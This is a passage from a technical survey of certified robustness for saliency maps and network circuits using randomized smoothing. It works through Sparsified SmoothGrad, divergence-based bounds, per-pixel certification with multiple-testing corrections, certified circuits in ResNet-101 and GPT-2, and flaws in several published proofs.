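This failure is partly due to Hoeffding's inequality. For pixels like A and B, whose scores never vary, the empirical Bernstein interval would give a margin of about 0.005 with the same 8,192 copies, which is small enough to separate them.

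### Sparsifying before averaging

Levine and colleagues changed the map. Their *Sparsified SmoothGrad* sets the highest-scored fraction $\tau$ of pixels in each noisy map to 1 and the rest to 0, then averages these sparsified maps. A pixel's smoothed score is now the share of noisy copies on which it ranks in the top $\tau$. If pixel A is always in the top tenth and pixel B never is, then with $\tau = 0.1$ their scores are 1 and 0, and the gap between them grows from 0.04 to 1.

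Sparsifying also limits how many pixels can have high scores. Every sparsified map of $d$ pixels contains $\tau d$ ones, so the averages add up to $\tau d$. Let $\tau = 0.1$, $K = 0.2d$, $\sigma = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.03$, and suppose a tenth of the pixels each rank in the top tenth on at least 46 percent of 8,192 copies. These pixels account for at least $0.046d$ of the total, which leaves at most $0.054d$ for the rest. The pixel at rank $0.3d$ can then score at most 0.27. Since $\Lambda(0.46) \approx 0.285$ is greater than this, at least half of the top 20 percent is certain to remain.

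This scoring loses detail among the top pixels. A pixel with the largest gradient on every copy scores 1, and so does a pixel that only just makes the top tenth on every copy.

A *relaxed* version keeps some of this detail. It sets the top fraction $\gamma$ of pixels to 1 and everything outside the top $\tau$ to 0, and divides each gradient in between by the gradient at the $\gamma$ cutoff. With $\gamma = \tau$ this is Sparsified SmoothGrad, and with $\gamma = 0$ it divides by the largest gradient, as scaled SmoothGrad does. On ImageNet, $\gamma = 0$ again gave certificates close to zero, but $\gamma = 0.01$ was only slightly worse than full sparsification. The certificates therefore improved because the top 1 percent of gradients no longer determined the scale for all the others, and setting the low scores to zero was not enough on its own.

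### A guarantee from the median rank

For Sparsified SmoothGrad, a pixel's ranks in the noisy maps already imply a certificate. Levine and colleagues define a pixel's *certified rank* as the smallest $k$ such that the pixel provably stays at least as high as every pixel now at rank $k$ or below. At most $k-1$ pixels can then overtake it, so it stays within the top $k$. Their theorem is that

$$\text{median rank} \le \tau d \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{certified rank} \le \frac{\tau d}{\Lambda(1/2)}.$$

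If a pixel's median rank is at most $\tau d$, it is in the top $\tau$ fraction on at least half of the noisy copies, so its average is at least $1/2$. It therefore stays above every pixel whose average is at most $\Lambda(1/2)$. Since the averages add up to $\tau d$, fewer than $\tau d/\Lambda(1/2)$ pixels can have an average above $\Lambda(1/2)$.

With unlimited copies and a very small change, $\Lambda(1/2)$ approaches $1/2$. For this case, Levine and colleagues suggest $\tau = K/(2d)$, which keeps every pixel with a median rank of at most $K/2$ in the top $K$. Realistic settings require a smaller $\tau$. For $\sigma = 0.2$, $\rho = 0.03$ and 8,192 copies, $\Lambda(1/2)$ is about 0.32, so $\tau$ must be at most 0.064 instead of 0.1 to keep these pixels in the top 20 percent.

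The argument works for any scoring rule that depends only on rank and never gives a lower-ranked pixel a higher score. Levine and colleagues note that scores that jump from 1 to 0 give the tightest bound of this kind.

### Results on photographs

In 2019, Levine and colleagues computed certificates for 64 ImageNet photographs and the network ResNet-50, with $K$ set to 20 percent of the pixel values and $\rho = 0.03$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Sparsified SmoothGrad had much larger certificates than scaled SmoothGrad. The main curves show the certified overlap that 60 percent of the images reached or exceeded, so the other 40 percent had weaker guarantees. Chance alone would give an overlap of 20 percent, so a certificate is most informative above that figure.

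The perturbation bound in this test was tiny, at a length of 0.03. In a photograph with 256 brightness levels, a change of that length can alter at most 58 of the 150,528 values, by one level each. The attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues, which may shift every value by 8 levels, can reach a length of about 12.

To test the maps under larger changes, Levine and colleagues attacked them on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 and $K$ at 25 percent. They adapted the earlier attack to measure changes by Euclidean length. The attack starts from a random change of the allowed length, follows the gradient that lowers the scores of the top pixels, and halves its step whenever the predicted class would change. A sparsified map has no useful gradient, so they attacked the relaxed version, with $\gamma = 0.01$ and $\tau = 0.1$.

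The relaxed version kept significantly more of its top pixels than SmoothGrad did, and about as many as Quadratic SmoothGrad. Quadratic SmoothGrad had almost no certificate on ImageNet, so a small certificate does not mean that a map is fragile. The attack was limited because it used a separately trained network with smooth units and averaged over only 512 noisy copies, while the defended map used 8,192.

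The formula partly explains why Levine and colleagues found their certificate loose for the large changes in these tests. At $\rho/\sigma = 1$ and $c = 0.031$, a pixel that scores 0.80 is certain to stay above only those pixels that score less than about 0.07. The bound must allow for the worst possible change for both pixels, but in a real network a change rarely affects all the important pairs that badly at once.

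### One bound for the whole map

Instead of bounding each pixel separately, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*, use one number to limit the change in the whole map. Differential privacy is a theory of randomized calculations whose output distribution hardly changes when one person's record changes. Here the image takes the place of the records. The Rényi version measures the difference between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ by a divergence of order $\nu > 1$:

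$$D_\nu(P \,\|\, Q) = \frac{1}{\nu - 1}\ln \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\!\left[\left(\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}\right)^{\!\nu}\right].$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are equal. For two Gaussian distributions whose means are $\rho$ apart, it equals $\nu\rho^2/(2\sigma^2)$, and no calculation on the noisy images can increase it.

Liu and colleagues give the pixel at rank $j$ of each noisy map a score $v_j$. These scores decline smoothly with rank and add up to 1, so the smoothed map also adds up to 1. It is therefore the probability distribution over pixels that results from drawing a noisy copy and picking one pixel with probability equal to its score. The pick uses only the noisy image, so the smoothed maps at $x$ and $x+\delta$ also differ by at most $\nu\rho^2/(2\sigma^2)$.

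The next step is to find how large the divergence must be before $k_0$ of the top $K$ pixels can drop out. At least $k_0$ pixels from outside must catch up with them, and the cheapest way to achieve this is to make the scores at ranks $K-k_0+1$ to $K+k_0$ equal. If $S$ is this set of ranks and $m_{[i]}$ is the $i$-th largest smoothed score, the required divergence is

$$\varepsilon = -\ln\!\left( 2k_0\left(\frac{1}{2k_0}\sum_{i\in S} m_{[i]}^{\,1-\nu}\right)^{\!\frac{1}{1-\nu}} + \sum_{i \notin S} m_{[i]} \right).$$

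Fewer than $k_0$ of the top pixels can drop out if $\rho < \sigma\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\nu}$ for some order $\nu$. This condition replaces both the half-space bound and the rank counting.

For Euclidean changes, the divergence bound can be much weaker than the half-space bound. Suppose that a sparsified map has 200 pixels and $K = 100$, that 100 pixels rank in the top half on 80 percent of noisy copies, and that the other 100 do so on 20 percent. With unlimited copies, the half-space bound guarantees that all of the top 100 remain for changes up to $0.84\sigma$. Dividing the scores by 100 makes them sum to 1, so the divergence bound applies. It guarantees that at least one top pixel remains for changes up to $0.67\sigma$, but that all 100 remain only up to $0.063\sigma$. The second guarantee is weak because a top pixel can drop out once its score equals that of a pixel outside the top 100, and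 making two of the 200 scores equal requires only a small divergence.

Levine and colleagues had found something similar in 2019. Lecuyer and colleagues had developed a bound for classifiers from differential privacy, and when Levine's group applied it to saliency scores, it was significantly looser than their own.

### Changes measured in other norms

The divergence approach is appealing because it can work with other kinds of noise. Liu and colleagues use generalized normal noise, whose density at $z$ is proportional to $e^{-(|z|/s)^b}$, where $s$ sets the width. A shape parameter of $b = 2$ gives Gaussian noise, $b = 1$ gives Laplace noise, and larger values give a flatter distribution with sharper edges. For changes $\delta$ limited in the $\ell_p$ norm, $(\sum_j |\delta_j|^p)^{1/p}$, they use Laplace noise when $p = 1$ and otherwise set $b$ to $p$ rounded up to an even number. For the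 $\ell_\infty$ norm, which limits the largest change to any single value, they cap $b$ near the logarithm of the number of pixels.

The method is sound for $\ell_1$ changes with Laplace noise and for $\ell_2$ changes with Gaussian noise. For $\ell_\infty$ changes, Liu and colleagues report a much tighter guarantee than converting the $\ell_2$ certificate gives, because the conversion loses a factor of $\sqrt d$. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and every value allowed to change by up to 0.03, they report a theoretical overlap of 50.8 percent.

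That guarantee cannot hold for a large image. Brightening all 150,528 values by 0.03 raises their sum by about 4,516, but independent noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ gives the sum a standard deviation of only 39, so the noisy copies of the two images hardly overlap. A base map could select entirely different pixels once the sum passed the halfway point between the two images' sums, and this switch would almost never occur on noisy copies of the original image. The proof goes wrong by calculating the divergence for noise in one coordinate instead of adding the divergences of all the independent coordinates.

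Kumar, Levine and colleagues had already proved a general limit for classifiers in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020). With independent noise of fixed variance, the largest certifiable change in the $\ell_\infty$ norm shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input values. Generalized normal noise can improve on Gaussian noise by at most a constant factor when $d$ is large. The same limit applies to top pixels, because the classifier's two labels can be replaced by two different saliency maps. For $\sigma = 0.1$, 150,528 values and a vote of 99 to 1, their formulas give a limit of 0.0022 per value, and Gaussian noise certifies 0.0006, both smaller than one brightness level out of 256.

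*Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reaches the same conclusion using divergences. The variance of Gaussian noise must grow in proportion to $d^{\,1-2/p}$ to keep an $\ell_p$ guarantee constant for $p$ above 2. For large $p$, that much noise would soon obscure the image.

### The claim of twice the robustness

Liu and colleagues also tested their maps under attack, and those results do not depend on the disputed guarantee. They used the network VGG-16 and photographs from VOC2007, a collection with boxes drawn around the objects. With 50 noisy copies, their maps kept about 10 percent more of their top pixels than Sparsified SmoothGrad did, and the advantage grew as the number of copies fell.

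| Noisy copies | Liu and colleagues' method | Sparsified SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 65.7% | 57.0% |
| 15 | 60.8% | 47.7% |

The claim of "twice more robust" refers to the results with five copies, where the measured overlap was more than double. No certificate supports this claim, because with five copies of a 150,528-value image and $\alpha = 0.05$, the Hoeffding margin is 1.25 times the range of the scores and therefore excludes no possible score.

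The attack was also indirect, because Liu and colleagues searched for changes that disrupted the plain gradient map and then applied those changes to both smoothed maps. An attack on the smoothed maps themselves might give different results.

Ties probably explain part of the advantage. With five copies, a pixel's score in Sparsified SmoothGrad can take only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so thousands of pixels share a score and the method must choose among them arbitrarily. Liu and colleagues' scores decline gradually over tens of thousands of ranks, which leaves few exact ties even with five copies.

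They also checked how many of the top pixels fell inside the boxes around the objects. Their maps did better than those from Sparsified SmoothGrad, even when they broke ties in the Sparsified SmoothGrad maps using the sum of the unsparsified noisy maps. This shows that their maps match human annotations of where the object is, although a network may also rely on the background.

### Later certificates for top-ranked items

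*Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2023) applies a similar divergence bound to attention, the weights that a vision transformer assigns to different parts of an image. The method adds Gaussian noise, removes much of it with a diffusion model, and computes the attention weights on the cleaned image. Denoising does not weaken the guarantee, because processing the noisy input further cannot increase the divergence.

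A reproduction study, *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025), found a problem in the original proof. The proof sets the limit at the smallest divergence among attention maps that keep enough of the top items, but that minimum is always zero because the unchanged map keeps all of them and has zero divergence. The reproduction argues that the limit should be the smallest divergence among maps that violate the overlap requirement, which is how Liu and colleagues pose the problem.

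Voting can also protect top-ranked items without Gaussian noise. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025) certifies which edges explain a prediction about a graph, a network of nodes joined by edges. The method divides the graph into parts and combines their explanations by vote. Setting aside the rule for ties, an explanatory edge is safe against $M$ altered edges if it leads its strongest rival by more than $2M$ votes. The factor of 2 arises for the same reason as in $2\rho/\sigma$, since each alteration can take a vote from one edge and give a vote to another. The guarantee holds with certainty because the voting uses no random sampling.

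For search engines, *RobustMask* (2025) randomly masks words to certify that an attacker cannot move a document ranked below the top $K$ into the top $K$ by substituting words in it.

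## Certifying individual pixels

Anani and colleagues certify each pixel separately, because an overlap certificate does not identify which pixels stay in place. For each pixel, they count the noisy maps in which it falls in the top $K$ percent. If the result is the same in enough maps, the method certifies the pixel as "important" or "unimportant". Otherwise, it abstains and colors the pixel gray.

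This turns a saliency map into a segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel of an image. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) had already introduced a certificate for models that segment street scenes. The method abstains on unstable pixels, which solves the problems with two approaches the paper considers first. Treating the whole segmentation as a single answer fails because a change in any one pixel produces a different answer, so no answer wins a majority. Certifying every pixel and reporting the smallest radius also fails, since one unstable pixel on the border between two objects lowers the radius for all the others.

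### The vote and its radius

Let $h_i(z)$ be the value of pixel $i$, 1 or 0, in the sparsified map of $z$, with $K$ now a percentage. Its average $p_i(x) = \mathbb{E}[h_i(x+\epsilon)]$ is the share of noisy copies on which pixel $i$ makes the top $K$ percent. With a threshold $\tau$ of at least one half, the certified map is

$$g_i(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p_i(x) > \tau, \\ 0 & \text{if } 1 - p_i(x) > \tau, \\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

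Suppose that $p_i(x) > \tau$. By the Gaussian inequality, a change of length $\rho$ leaves a share of more than

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\tau) - \frac{\rho}{\sigma}\right),$$

and this is at least one half as long as

$$\rho \le R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau).$$

The same argument applied to $1 - p_i$ certifies the label "unimportant". For $\tau = 0.75$ the radius is about $0.67\sigma$. The allowance for the change is $\rho/\sigma$, half the allowance in the ranking certificate, because the only requirement is that each share stays on the same side of one half.

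However, the label is not a comparison between pixels. The shares add up to $K$ percent of the pixel count, so at most $K/\tau$ percent of the pixels can have a share above $\tau$. With $K = 50$ and $\tau = 0.75$, the certified important pixels may cover anywhere from none of the image to two thirds of it.

A small $K$ makes certification easier because it labels most pixels unimportant, whatever the map shows. If the top 5 percent were random pixels in every noisy map, each pixel would be unimportant on 95 percent of the copies. With enough copies, the method would certify every pixel as unimportant, even though the maps are pure noise. With $K = 50$, it would abstain on nearly every pixel of the same maps.

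### Abstention inside the radius

At the edge of the radius, the guaranteed share is only one half. The majority label stays the same, but the certified map requires a share above $\tau$, so it may abstain on the altered image.

Fischer and colleagues claim more than this, stating as a theorem that $g_i(x+\delta) = g_i(x)$ for every pixel on which the method does not abstain at $x$. Their proof applies the certificate of Cohen and colleagues to the most common class, which shows that this class stays the most common but not that its share stays above $\tau$. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) repeats the stronger claim that a certified pixel will "not change its output", as do Anani and colleagues.

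The five-pixel network gives a counterexample. Let $\sigma = 0.01$ and $\tau = 0.75$, and count the top 20 percent of pixels, here the single highest, as important. The image lies 0.0071 from the seam, so pixel 1 ranks highest on 76.0 percent of noisy copies, and the method certifies it as important up to a radius of 0.0067. Darkening pixel 1 by 0.001 and brightening pixel 4 by 0.001, a change of length 0.0014, lowers that share to 71.4 percent. This is below $\tau$, so the method abstains. The majority label changes only at 0.0071, just outside the certified radius.

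No change within the radius can turn "important" into "unimportant" or the reverse, though it can turn either label into an abstention. Guaranteeing that the label stays the same requires a larger share at $x$. A share above 91.1 percent at $x$ stays above 75 percent for all changes up to $0.67\sigma$, since $\Phi(0.674 + 0.674) \approx 0.911$.

Neither version of the theorem covers the gray pixels. A change to the image can give them a label, so the number of certified pixels can rise as well as fall.

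### Counting votes for many pixels

The exact shares are unknown, so Anani and colleagues test each pixel on a sample, using the following algorithm from Fischer and colleagues.

1. Draw a small batch of noisy copies, compute their maps, and guess each pixel's label from the majority.
2. Draw $q$ fresh copies and count how many agree with the guess. Call this count $k_i$.
3. For each pixel, compute the p-value $P(\text{Bin}(q, \tau) \ge k_i)$, the largest probability of so much agreement if the true share were no higher than $\tau$.
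4. Correct for the number of pixels, certify those whose p-values are small enough, and abstain on the rest.
5. Report the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$, which is the same for every certified pixel.

The two batches must be separate for the same reason that a reference map must not depend on the noisy maps it is compared with. A wrong guess from the first batch normally leaves the pixel uncertified and does not raise the chance of a false certificate.

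An image of 224 by 224 pixels requires 50,176 tests at once. If each had a failure probability of 0.001, about 50 pixels could receive false certificates. The Bonferroni correction divides $\alpha$ by the number of pixels and requires every p-value to be at most $0.001/50{,}176 \approx 2 \times 10^{-8}$. When all $q$ votes agree, the p-value is $\tau^q$, so the smallest sufficient number of votes is

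$$q \ge \frac{\ln(50{,}176/0.001)}{-\ln \tau}.$$

| Threshold $\tau$ | Radius | Unanimous votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | $0.25\sigma$ | 35 |
| 0.75 | $0.67\sigma$ | 62 |
| 0.90 | $1.28\sigma$ | 169 |
| 0.95 | $1.64\sigma$ | 346 |
| 0.99 | $2.33\sigma$ | 1,765 |

A single pixel at $\tau = 0.75$ can be certified with 25 unanimous votes, so testing 50,176 pixels takes only about two and a half times as many copies. The correction also reduces how much disagreement a pixel can have and still be certified. With 100 copies, a pixel needs 89 votes if tested alone and 96 with Bonferroni. With 1,000 copies, the corrected requirement falls to about 82 percent of the votes. Many gray pixels in a map made from 100 copies may therefore have a true share above 75 percent that the sample is too small to prove.

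The Holm correction is never stricter than Bonferroni. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with $\alpha/N$, the next with $\alpha/(N-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. The chance of wrongly certifying any pixel is still at most $\alpha$. Suppose that $N_0$ of the $N$ pixels should not be certified. When the procedure reaches the first of these, it has passed at most $N - N_0$ pixels, so the threshold is at most $\alpha/N_0$. By the union bound, the chance that any of the $N_0$ pixels has a p-value below $\alpha/N_0$ is at most $\alpha$. The argument does not require the pixels to be independent.

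Holm helps only when most pixels are stable. The smallest p-value must still meet the Bonferroni limit, so 61 copies are too few to certify any pixel at $\tau = 0.75$. With 100 copies, a pixel with 95 votes passes if at least 83 percent of the pixels have 96 or more. In Fischer and colleagues' tests on street scenes, using Bonferroni instead of Holm raised the share of abstentions by at most 0.3 percentage points in most settings and by 1.7 points in one. They still recommend Holm because it takes only a tenth of a second.

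A user who can tolerate a few wrong pixels needs fewer votes per pixel. Fischer and colleagues describe a version that limits the probability of $k$ or more false certificates to $\alpha$. Its simplest form raises the limit on each p-value from $\alpha/N$ to $k\alpha/N$. Allowing 1 percent of the 50,176 pixels to be wrong would reduce the number of unanimous votes required from 62 to 41. This may be a reasonable trade-off for a saliency map, because people look at regions more than at single pixels.

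The method scales to much larger images. Fischer and colleagues applied it to photographs of street scenes with two million pixels each, using $\sigma = 0.25$, $\tau = 0.75$ and 100 copies. Their certified segmentation labeled 88 percent of pixels correctly at a radius of 0.17 and abstained on 11 percent. The underlying network, trained on noisy images, reached 91 percent without a certificate, and a network trained normally reached 97 percent. Certification took 93 seconds per image, compared with half a second for an ordinary run.

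### Which saliency methods earn certificates

Anani and colleagues compared 12 saliency methods on five ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-18, ResNet-152, Wide ResNet-50-2, VGG-11 and the transformer ViT-B/16. They used 100 photographs that ResNet-18 and VGG-11 classify with high confidence. The main settings were $\sigma = 0.15$, $\tau = 0.75$, $\alpha = 0.001$ and 100 noisy copies, which give a radius of 0.10. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change within this radius can shift at most 650 of an image's 150,528 values by one of 256 levels.

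The 12 methods belong to three families:

- Backpropagation methods pass a signal backward through the network. They include the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, input times gradient, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).
- Activation methods combine the feature maps of a late layer into a coarse picture. They are CAM, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Layer-CAM.
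- Perturbation methods hide parts of the image and record how the output changes. They are Occlusion and RISE.

Anani and colleagues computed each map twice, once at the input and once at the network's final spatial layer, and enlarged the coarse final-layer maps to image size. They left out LRP and CAM for the transformer because neither extends to it directly.

#### Share of pixels certified

RISE had the largest share of certified pixels at the input layer, LRP came second, and the other backpropagation methods had almost none. Raising $\sigma$ to reach radii of 0.17 and 0.22 reduced the share for most methods.

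How RISE and LRP build their maps probably explains much of their lead. RISE covers the image with 6,000 random masks and averages them, weighted by the class score. Each mask is an enlarged 6-by-6 grid in which every cell stays visible with probability 0.1. The cells are about 37 pixels wide, so neighboring pixels get similar scores, and noise rarely moves one pixel into or out of the top half without its neighbors. LRP passes the class score back through the network to the pixels, dividing it among the units of each layer in proportion to their contributions. In the version that Anani and colleagues used, most convolutional layers count only positive contributions. This prevents large positive and negative terms in those layers from nearly canceling and leaving a remainder that noise easily changes.

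Anani and colleagues instead see RISE as showing an advantage of random masks over a fixed pattern, because Occlusion, which slides a 16-pixel square across the image, had a high share only at the final layer. But the RISE masks are also much coarser, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of randomness. RISE also takes a lot of compute, since a single certified map at the input layer requires 600,000 runs of the network (6,000 masks for each of 100 noisy copies).

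Anani and colleagues attribute the low shares for integrated gradients and input times gradient to multiplication by the input, which carries the noise into the map. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the plain gradient also had a share near zero and does not multiply by the input. The gradient's jumps at the seams of the network affect all three methods.

Coarse maps do well on this measure. The final spatial layer of a ResNet has only 7 by 7 positions, so a whole map depends on 49 numbers, and every method was more stable there than at the input. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation had the highest shares at the final layer of the convolutional networks, but this is because their maps there are nearly constant grid patterns that hardly change with noise or with the content of the photograph. Anani and colleagues attribute these patterns to max-pooling, which keeps only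 the largest value in each small block.

#### Localization on image grids

To test whether the certified pixels are in the right place, Anani and colleagues joined four photographs of different classes into a 2-by-2 grid and computed a map for one class. The certified localization score is the fraction of certified important pixels that lie in that class's quarter of the grid. Random placement would give 25 percent.

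With $K = 10$ percent, LRP, RISE and Occlusion placed nearly all their certified important pixels in the correct quarter. At the final layer, CAM and Grad-CAM did too, while the gradient and guided backpropagation performed at chance. At the input layer, activation methods did worse than chance because they use high-level features that don't correspond to individual input pixels. On the transformer, most activation methods lost their advantage even at the final layer, and RISE had the best combination of stability and localization.

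The localization score favors methods that certify very few pixels. At the input layer of ResNet-18 and a radius of 0.10, the plain gradient scored highest of all the backpropagation methods, ahead of LRP, although it had almost no certified pixels. Gray pixels do not count in the fraction, so a map with a single certified important pixel would score 100 percent if that pixel were in the correct quarter. Stricter voting can also raise the score this way. Raising $\tau$ from 0.60 to 0.75 improved nearly every method's localization, probably because only the most consistent pixels remained. At $\tau = 0.95$ almost all certificates disappeared. With 100 copies this was inevitable, because $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$ is above $\alpha$ even for a single pixel.

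Anani and colleagues also state that the localization score stays the same for every change within the radius. That does not follow, because labels can turn into abstentions and gray pixels can gain labels. A weaker bound holds if we count majority labels on the altered image. Suppose a map has 20,000 certified important pixels in the correct quarter, 2,000 elsewhere, and 10,000 gray pixels elsewhere. Its score is 91 percent. After any change within the radius, the 20,000 pixels still have a majority for "important". In the worst case, the other 12,000 do too, so the score on the altered image is at least $20{,}000/32{,}000$, or 62.5 percent.

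#### Deleting the certified pixels

The third test measures faithfulness. Anani and colleagues set the certified important pixels to zero in steps, starting with those certified at the smallest $K$, and measured how fast the network lost confidence in the correct class. At the input layer of ResNet-18, confidence fell fastest for LRP and RISE and slowest for Grad-CAM.

At the final layer, most methods changed the predicted class after the first step, including the gradient and guided backpropagation, whose grids are uninformative. Anani and colleagues suspect that deleting a grid of pixels creates an artificial pattern that confuses the network whether or not those pixels mattered. The number of deleted pixels also differs between methods. A method with few certified important pixels deletes little and so tends to cause a small drop, so the test partly measures stability again.

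Only LRP and RISE did well on all three tests at the input layer. This result is more convincing than any single ranking because a constant pattern can score well on stability, and a few pixels that are correct by chance can score well on localization, but neither can score well on both.

### The same vote for circuits

The method needs only a yes-or-no answer for each component and a way to add noise, so the components need not be pixels. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) applies it to circuits, which are sets of network components that researchers believe produce a particular behavior. To find the circuit for crocodiles, researchers run the network on crocodile photographs, score each component by its contribution, and keep the highest-scoring fraction. Swapping a few photographs can change the result a lot, so the circuit may reflect those particular photographs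 more than crocodiles in general.

The noise therefore changes the set of examples. Each round deletes each example independently with probability $p_{\text{del}}$ and searches for the circuit again using the rest. A component is certified "in" if it appears in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the resulting circuits and "out" if it is absent from more than a fraction $\tau$ of them. The certified circuit consists of the components certified "in".

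Suppose that someone replaces $r$ examples. With probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, a round deletes all $r$ of them, and what remains then has the same distribution for the old set and the new one. The share of rounds that include a component can therefore change by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. A share above $\tau$ stays above one half if $\tau - (1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}) \ge 1/2$, which gives

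$$r \le \frac{\ln(1.5 - \tau)}{\ln p_{\text{del}}}.$$

Anani and colleagues obtain this limit from an earlier theorem about sequences. The theorem also covers adding and removing examples. For image classifiers, they use $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$. With these values the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one edit.

They describe the certified circuit as provably unchanged within this limit, but their proof again guarantees only the majority label. With $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, replacing one photograph can lower the share of rounds that include a component by up to 0.4. Even a component included in every round is then guaranteed a share of only 0.6, below the threshold of 0.95. The proof therefore leaves open that a single replacement could remove components from the certified circuit, though it rules out their becoming certified "out".

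#### Results on images

For the main test, Anani and colleagues used 50 photographs for each of 100 ImageNet classes and 1,000 rounds of deletion. The components were 3,840 feature channels of ResNet-101. They judged a circuit by switching off every channel outside it and measuring how often the network still recognized the circuit's class. Besides ordinary ImageNet photographs, they tested the circuits on photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong (ImageNet-A), photographs of objects in unusual settings (OOD-CV), blurred photographs (ImageNet-C) and photographs of objects outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes (ImageNet-O). The table shows each type of circuit at its most accurate size.

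| Test images | Accuracy, full network | Accuracy, ordinary circuit | Accuracy, certified circuit | Channels kept, ordinary | Channels kept, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% | 27% |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% | 42% |
| ImageNet-O | 81% | 93% | 98% | 70% | 42% |

The certified circuits were smaller and more accurate than the ordinary ones in every case. Averaging over many rounds explains only part of the gain, because a simple majority vote over the same 1,000 rounds, without the threshold, beat the ordinary circuits but did clearly worse than the certified ones. Pictures of what the channels respond to suggest a reason. In the circuit for digital watches, the certified channels responded to watch faces, while many of the channels on which the method abstained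 responded to hands and wrists.

However, each circuit is tested only on images from its own class, so a circuit that labeled every picture "crocodile" would score 100 percent on crocodiles. This may be why a network with most of its channels switched off appears to beat the full network by 87 percentage points on ImageNet-A. The highest score also suggests this explanation, because it came on pictures of objects that belong to none of the 1,000 classes. The gains also depend on the network and the scoring rule. On ViT-B/16, the best accuracies of the two types of circuit differed by at most about 2 points, and when Anani and colleagues scored the ResNet-101 channels by their activation, accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 80 to 82 percent.

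The network's response to each photograph does not depend on which other photographs remain, so Anani and colleagues compute the scores once per photograph and reuse them in every round. This cuts the time for 1,000 rounds from about 1,000 seconds per class to 2.4 seconds.

#### Language models and large radii

Anani and colleagues certified the connections between components in the small language model GPT-2, using 100 example prompts for each of three tasks. One task is choosing the correct one of two names to complete a sentence. On prompts like those used to find the circuits, certified and uncertified circuits both reached 100 percent accuracy, but the certified ones had 38 to 75 percent fewer connections.

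The reported guarantees are also much larger than for images, with up to 59 edits, but the largest require $p_{\text{del}} = 0.99$, which leaves one prompt per round on average. In 37 percent of rounds ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$), no prompt remains. If the search leaves a connection out when it has no prompts, that connection can appear in at most 63 percent of rounds, which is below every threshold that Anani and colleagues used. A connection can thus be certified "in" only if the search includes it without seeing any examples. Always keeping at least one prompt would avoid this problem, but it would change the noise distribution, and the formula for $r$ would need a new proof. The guarantee of nine edits for the task with two names does not have this problem because it uses $p_{\text{del}} = 0.95$, which leaves five prompts on average and almost never none.

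More examples make large guarantees meaningful. With only 50 photographs per class, a guarantee against 59 edits would have to hold even if every photograph were replaced with a picture of something else, and the accuracy of circuits with this guarantee fell noticeably. When each class has 1,000 photographs, about ten remain in each round, and the circuits certified for 59 edits were more accurate than ordinary circuits on all five image collections.

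## Certifying the cosine similarity of two maps

The certificates so far bound single numbers, but cosine similarity compares two maps as whole vectors. The Gaussian inequality applies to an average, so it does not directly bound the cosine between two smoothed maps, which is a ratio calculated after averaging. Combining separate limits for each pixel gives a loose bound, because it has to allow every pixel to change by its maximum at the same time. A certificate for the cosine therefore first bounds how far the smoothed map can move, then finds the largest angle that a movement of that length can produce.

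### How far the smoothed map can move

Let $m(z)$ be the base map of an image $z$, let $\bar m(x) = \mathbb{E}[m(x+\epsilon)]$ be the smoothed map, and suppose that no base map is longer than $M$. Then for every change of length at most $\rho$,

$$\|\bar m(x+\delta) - \bar m(x)\| \;\le\; \Delta = 2M\left(2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho}{2\sigma}\right) - 1\right).$$

The two smoothed maps average the same base maps with different weights, so their difference is

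$$\int m(z)\,\big(\mu_{x+\delta}(z) - \mu_x(z)\big)\,dz,$$

and its length is at most $M$ times the total difference between the two densities. The densities are equal on the plane halfway between the two centers. When the centers are $\rho$ apart, each cloud has a share $\Phi(\rho/2\sigma)$ on its own side of that plane and $1 - \Phi(\rho/2\sigma)$ on the other. The clouds therefore differ by $2\Phi(\rho/2\sigma) - 1$ on each side, and adding the two sides gives $\Delta$.

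The limit is $0.16M$ for $\rho/\sigma = 0.2$ and $0.32M$ for $\rho/\sigma = 0.4$. The number of pixels does not appear in the formula. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) points out that the obvious extension of the proof for single numbers would introduce the pixel count through the expected length of a Gaussian vector, so it adjusts the proof.

The limit is also exact. *RetrievalGuard* (2022), which certifies image search, gives an example with one input coordinate that amounts to a map equal to $M$ for positive inputs and $-M$ for negative ones. The smoothed map is $M(2\Phi(x/\sigma) - 1)$, and its value changes by exactly $\Delta$ when $x$ moves from $-\rho/2$ to $\rho/2$.

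That example needs maps with opposite signs. If no map has negative entries, the difference between the smoothed maps is one nonnegative vector minus another, each of length at most $\Delta/2$. The angle between two nonnegative vectors is at most 90 degrees, so the limit falls to $\Delta/\sqrt2$.

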